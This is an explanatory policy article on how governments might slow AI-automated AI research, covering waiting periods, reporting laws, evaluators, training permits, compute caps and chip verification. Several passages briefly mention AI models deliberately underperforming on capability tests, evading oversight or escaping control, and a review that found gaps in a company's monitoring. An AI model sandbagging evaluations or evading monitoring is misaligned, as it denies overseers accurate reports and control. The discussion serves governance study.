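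Companies could also avoid a longer wait by improving their models in small steps, so that no model was "much more capable" than the one before. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through a full waiting period. The exception for safety work is harder to police. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also made language models much more useful as products. An inspector could not tell from the title of such a project alone whether it would speed up the loop.

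### What outsiders can see

Nobody can enforce a waiting period without knowing which models a company uses in its research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of algorithmic improvement and any incidents involving internal systems. Companies would also explain how they decide to give AI a larger role in research. These reports would help a regulator decide when to act and then check whether a rule had worked, though they would not themselves weaken any link in the loop.

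California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already covers some internal use of AI models by their developers. A large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law does not require developers to disclose how much of their research AI does, so a company can comply without revealing anything about the strength of its feedback loop. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

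The EU AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The voluntary code of practice asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which helps with models they intend to sell. But a model used only to help build its successors might escape the Act altogether. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify what companies should measure.

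Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, but its promises are not legally binding. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue. This could help them avoid misunderstandings, but neither country promised to limit training or let the other inspect its laboratories.

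Outside evaluators can see more than a regulator who reads reports. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that under Amodei's September plan, they would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI promised to match it. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements to those of the American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the agency that supervises national banks.

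The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the commitment but writes that neither company has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that written risk assessments will restrain a company that doesn't take them seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy of its own.

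In their review, METR and Redwood found ways around OpenAI's monitoring that the company had missed, but they had to rely on its word that it had fixed them. An evaluator with the right to retest the fixes, and to tell a regulator if the company refused, would provide a stronger check.

### Permission to continue

A government could go further and require permission for particular steps in the loop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but his outline would let regulators block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model if they considered the risk unacceptable. Once a model passed a set level of capability, its developer could not train or deploy it further without matching improvements in safety. He leaves a government agency to set the levels and suggests none himself.

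OpenAI supports a similar condition in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet make an equally rigorous case for an AI model.

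Training permits could interrupt the loop more effectively than approval to sell a finished product, because they would come earlier. But a permit works only if someone is prepared to refuse it, since routine approval would merely slow the loop.

The agency would also need a measure that companies could not easily get around. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI considers perplexity the closest available approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress.

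However, perplexity may be a poor measure of the loop's strength, because it mostly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models took over more and more of its research. Tests of research ability would measure the loop's strength more directly, but developers could train models to do badly on them, and some models might do so without being trained to.

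Chan and colleagues also suggest limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period, and rules to keep some automated research on isolated networks. In an emergency, data centre operators could pause specific research jobs while customers continued to use the same company's products. This would make it less disruptive for a government to act on early evidence, because it wouldn't have to shut down a whole company.

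The operator would first have to know which jobs were research. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses but may not know what the customer is running on them. Google and other large developers also own many of their data centres, so in those centres the operator would be the company the government wanted to stop. Companies could agree in advance to label their research jobs, and outside evaluators could check the labels.

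### Limits on compute and algorithms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, wants a much broader halt. In 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence", which the United States and China would lead. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, so the ban would rule out new models much less capable than today's best. People could keep using existing models that the parties considered safe.

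Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. The limit is low because small clusters can do large calculations given enough time. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the format developers commonly use for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, and a secret cluster of 160 would take less than five months.

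A fixed limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a training run within the limit could after four years produce a model that would have needed 81 times as much compute at the start. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. That ban acts on people and knowledge, the links that governments have found hardest to control. A researcher can think of a better algorithm without using any chips that an inspector could count.

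Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, and his approach leaves algorithm research legal. The choice depends partly on whether companies or governments can be trusted to test models well. A compute cap can apply before a dangerous ability appears, while a capability threshold applies only after someone has built a model and found the ability. But a compute cap treats a harmless model for studying proteins like any other model of the same size unless the rule makes an exception.

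Governments that signed an agreement would still have to decide how to respond to those that didn't. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries say in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated AI research. They refer readers to the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" (2026) on deterrence and the design of agreements. A deterrent threat could make an agreement more credible, but an unclear one could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

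### Does software progress need ever more compute?

A cap on compute would eventually stall the software loop too if researchers always need larger experiments to find better algorithms. If AI researchers can make the same discoveries with small experiments, the loop could accelerate on chips that companies already own, and a regulator would have to restrict the research itself.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to settle this in "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When it is well above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. When it is near 0, more of one achieves little without more of the other, as with cars and drivers.

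Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies could easily replace researchers with compute, they should have responded by buying far more compute per researcher. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu calculated an elasticity of substitution between the two of about 2.6.

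Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, measuring compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, which may be what matters for research. Those models had grown enormously, and under this measure the elasticity fell to about 0. The two results have opposite implications for a regulator. The table uses a standard economic formula to work out what would happen if AI multiplied research labour while compute stayed fixed, assuming labour and compute were equally important at the start.

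| Increase in research labour | Research output with an elasticity of 2.6 | Research output with an elasticity of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | About 4.6-fold | No increase |
| 100-fold | About 35-fold | No increase |

Four companies provide little data for such an important number, and researchers had to estimate much of what the companies spent. Also, no company before 2025 had millions of AI systems doing research, and such a workforce might design cheaper experiments that people never had time to work out.

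Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. They also cite estimates by Anson Ho and Whitfill under which the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if compute were not a constraint.

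In "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without important innovations from those years, and found that these innovations together explained less than a 10-fold gain. Other innovations they found in the literature added less than another 10-fold.

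Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, which helps large models more than small ones. In experiments with models of different sizes, its advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grew with the amount of compute. Extrapolating this trend and adding the other improvements can account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. Most of that gain depended on the growth of training runs, so developers who had kept their models small would have gained far less from the same ideas.

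This supports the case for a compute cap, and suggests that a cap would lose its force more slowly than the threefold yearly improvement implies. However, ideas that are used at large scale can be discovered at small scale. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, and the larger model took three and a half days. A cap on large runs would still have allowed that discovery, but it would have stopped others from learning how much the transformer could do.

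Under a cap, researchers might therefore collect ideas that they could not yet use at full scale. The loop would slow while the cap lasted but could speed up sharply if the cap ended. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of power or capital may limit this growth even without a cap. Companies could help settle the question by reporting how large their successful experiments were and how well small ones predicted the results.

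### Checking what the chips are doing

Countries that agreed to limit AI would want to check each other's compliance without revealing their own secrets. "Verifying International Agreements on AI" (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to oversee developers that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. If one method failed, the others might still expose a violation.

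Much of this technology either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined government. "Verification for International AI Governance" (Harack and colleagues, 2025) also treats verification as something states must start developing before they need it. A government that began only after signing an agreement would have to rely at first on cruder evidence, such as chip sales, satellite images of data centres and the testimony of employees.

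In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to inspect AI training that resembles an audit of a company's accounts. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. The company would later give inspectors a record of the training, and the inspectors would repeat only small parts of the training to see whether they got a model with the same fingerprint. They could do this on a secure computer so that the model's parameters did not leak.

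Inspectors would not have to check every chip either. If a company used 1 per cent of a data centre's chips for a banned run, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used for it. If the company used only 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. Sampling therefore works best against large violations, as long as the inspectors know about every data centre and the chips' records are genuine.

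Telling training apart from ordinary use is harder. When a company pretrains a large model, its chips exchange data constantly, while copies of a finished model can run almost independently. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder pretraining but let the company serve customers. But in reinforcement learning, much of the compute is used to run copies of a model as they attempt tasks, which looks more like ordinary use.

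Automated research can look even more like ordinary use. An AI system that designs a better training algorithm may just be writing text and code, as it does for paying customers. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to read some of its work or see which research projects the company had assigned to it, so evaluators inside the laboratory matter even if monitors on the chips work perfectly.

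Other work could escape inspection altogether. A government might hide a small data centre or use chips it bought before the agreement. Researchers could study algorithms on unregistered computers, and anyone can build on an open-weight model already in circulation. A violator would still need a lot of compute to turn a better algorithm into a frontier model, unless algorithms had improved so much that a small cluster was enough. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every banned experiment at first, but their task becomes harder the longer a limit lasts.

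### A rush when the pause ends

Critics of a pause warn that developers would catch up as soon as it ended. If the pause covered only training, chip factories would keep running. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a company that stopped for a year could return with a run more than four times as large as its last one. It might also have a year's worth of new algorithms to try. Society would then face in a few weeks the changes that would otherwise have been spread over a year.

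Anthropic's delay is a small example of catching up after a pause, since the company expects its continuing research to recover part of the six weeks. But catching up does not by itself put developers ahead of where they would have been without a pause. If researchers had learned to control the models better in the meantime, the same capabilities would arrive with better safeguards.

A regulator could also make the return less sudden. It could limit purchases of chips during the pause, or let companies increase the size of their training runs in steps, with a new safety review required at each step. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given time, and this limit would apply after the pause as well as during it. The government would then have to keep its powers after the emergency had passed, which makes the danger of abuse more serious.

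### Rivals that carry on

OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that stops alone loses time, and perhaps customers, to rivals that keep improving. The best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a six-week delay by every closed developer would cut that lead by about a third if open developers were not delayed too.

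Amodei replies that the rules should be compulsory. He has called law "the only way to ensure widespread compliance", according to UA.News. If all American companies had to wait, none would fall behind another by obeying, though they might still lose ground to China. Amodei would keep controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres, so that American companies had more time to spare.

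Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that fear of China is not a strong objection to a pause. He would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer matters because an agreement with China would remove only Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. Amodei also argues against stopping because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely.

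The disagreement with Häggström is about what researchers can achieve in the time they gain. Slowing down is a sensible compromise if a year of safety work would be enough to control the next few generations of AI, but if nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, companies that slow down will reach the same danger a little later. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but he has not said what evidence would convince him.

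### The power to halt research

A government that can stop AI research can also misuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. In an industry where a few months' lead may be worth billions, an official could do this by approving one company's safety case faster than its rivals'. Companies might abuse such rules too. Those that agree on the pace of research could also agree to keep out competitors or raise prices, which is why Amodei asks for only limited exemptions from competition law.

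Legislators could reduce the danger by fixing the tests and deadlines in advance, requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal to a court. They could also have one body test models and another decide whether to halt a run. These safeguards take time, though, and a government may have only days to act if a system is escaping control. The law could let it order a short emergency stop at once but require a court's approval to extend it.

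Power could also become concentrated if the loop is not interrupted. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could let a company or a government overpower the institutions that now keep it in check. Their example of the favoured company is a reason to apply the same rules to government projects. If a military laboratory were exempt from a pause, the state could end up with the only AI systems still improving.

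### Benefits that arrive later

Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people could die because of a year's delay, and they would have no say in the decision. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a pause have to count these deaths, just as they count those that a disaster might cause.

A delay in AI research would not necessarily delay every cure by the same amount. Doctors need to run clinical trials and manufacturers need to build factories, so the lack of a better model may not be what delays a treatment. Researchers could also keep using existing models for medicine while a rule restricted their use in building new ones. Governments could give this medical research money and compute, as Chan and colleagues suggest for treatments of neglected diseases.

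Some benefits depend on the newest systems. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with the help of a research version of Claude, and that specialists in computer-checked proofs said they had verified the result. He could still have used that model under a waiting period that restricted only AI research, but not under a ban on training it. A rule on how companies use a new model in AI research therefore gives up fewer benefits than a rule on whether they may build it, but it requires inspectors to see much more of what happens inside the laboratory.
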